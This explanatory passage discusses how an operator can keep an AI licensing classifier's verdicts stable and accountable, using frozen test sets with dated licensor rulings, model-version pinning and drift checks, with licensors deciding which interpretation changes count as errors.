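The frozen set should contain clips that each licensor accepted, clips it rejected and plenty of borderline ones, all with dated rulings. The operator has to keep these clips out of the prompt, because the test is invalid if the model has already seen the answers. The set also needs stored requests to test the generating model, which makes a new clip each time, because the stored clips only test the classifier.

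With rulings attached, the set can also show which part of the system changed. If the classifier starts giving the fox's clips worse scores, either the clips have become worse or the classifier has become stricter. The stored clips and the studio's rulings on them never change, so only a change in the classifier can change their scores. Li tested this idea with 200 items that people had already scored. The judge rescored one of them for every five ordinary items. The method detected a real change of model version in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

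*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that an unchanged judge can make different errors on different versions of the system it scores. Comparisons between versions can therefore be unreliable, so people should recheck a sample of the judge's verdicts when the generating model changes.

The operator should renew part of the set regularly, perhaps a fifth each year. Users' requests change, and staff who keep adjusting a prompt to pass the same cases may end up with one that works only on those cases. The cases may also be in a newer model's training data. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 already-decided papers that it reported recognising, when about 5 acceptances would be expected. At each renewal, the operator should judge the outgoing and incoming cases with the same model, to avoid mistaking a change in the cases for drift.

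Pinning a model means requesting a particular dated version from the provider instead of the latest one. This prevents many surprises, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows its limits. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was left, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly even though the prompts were identical.

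No single difference passed the study's strictest test, and Facchini could not tell whether the provider had replaced the model or was running it differently. Even so, a model's unchanged name is weak evidence that its behaviour hasn't changed. The providers' notice periods for retiring models ranged from zero to six months. An operator should therefore run the frozen cases on a schedule, even when nothing seems to have changed, and store the verdicts while the old model is still available. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers controls when the model changes.

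Facchini also recommends recording the model version with every response. For licences, the record should also include the prompt version, the clause versions and the precedents the model received. The operator can then replay the frozen cases with one component changed at a time. If it replaced the model and edited the prompt on the same day, it can run all four combinations of old and new model and prompt.

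Each year, the operator can send each licensor about 20 of its old cases, without the earlier answers, to check whether it still agrees with its own rulings, which versioning doesn't reveal. Fifty licensors would make about 1,000 rulings a year. If a licensor reverses itself on three of its 20, the operator shows it the earlier rulings and asks whether its view has changed or the cases were always close.

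### Who decides which changes are errors

Some changes in interpretation, however, are desirable. Lu and colleagues labelled 50,000 posts before and after a change of policy, and 10,000 of the labels changed. A moderation system that kept its original labels would have been wrong about a fifth of the posts under the new policy. Licensors change their minds too, and an estate that once refused all comedy may later permit it.

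The frozen set therefore measures change, and someone with authority over the clause has to decide whether the change is an error. For a restriction on the singer's voice, the estate decides. The operator is responsible for making the system follow the estate's reading, and the model's developer has no say in what the estate meant. A change that no new text or ruling explains should count as an error until the licensor decides otherwise, even if it makes the model stricter.

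In the worked example, the operator would keep blocking the 20 clips that the new version passes and keep allowing any of the 60 newly flagged clips that a licensor had already accepted. It would send the rest of the flagged clips to the relevant licensors. The studio may well prefer some of the new verdicts, for instance if the new version detected a threatening shadow that everyone had missed. The studio's ruling then becomes a dated precedent, and the operator corrects the label in the frozen set.

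A licensor's new ruling on its own clause can't apply to earlier outputs, and it should be a possible reading of the clause. The studio could reasonably decide that slammed doors are frightening after all. But if it announced that "nothing frightening" now bars the fox from any clip longer than a minute, it would be asking for a new restriction, which the operator would have to accept before it became binding. If the change affects a joint clause, such as an agreed exception for the fox in the haunted house, the publisher has to approve it too.

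The agreement on who may decide for the licensor should also provide for a successor, so that a new brand manager can't reverse earlier decisions by accident. The licence also needs a procedure for disputes, because an outside auditor can establish that the model's verdicts changed on a certain date, but deciding whether the studio's new reading fits the words it signed requires interpreting the contract.
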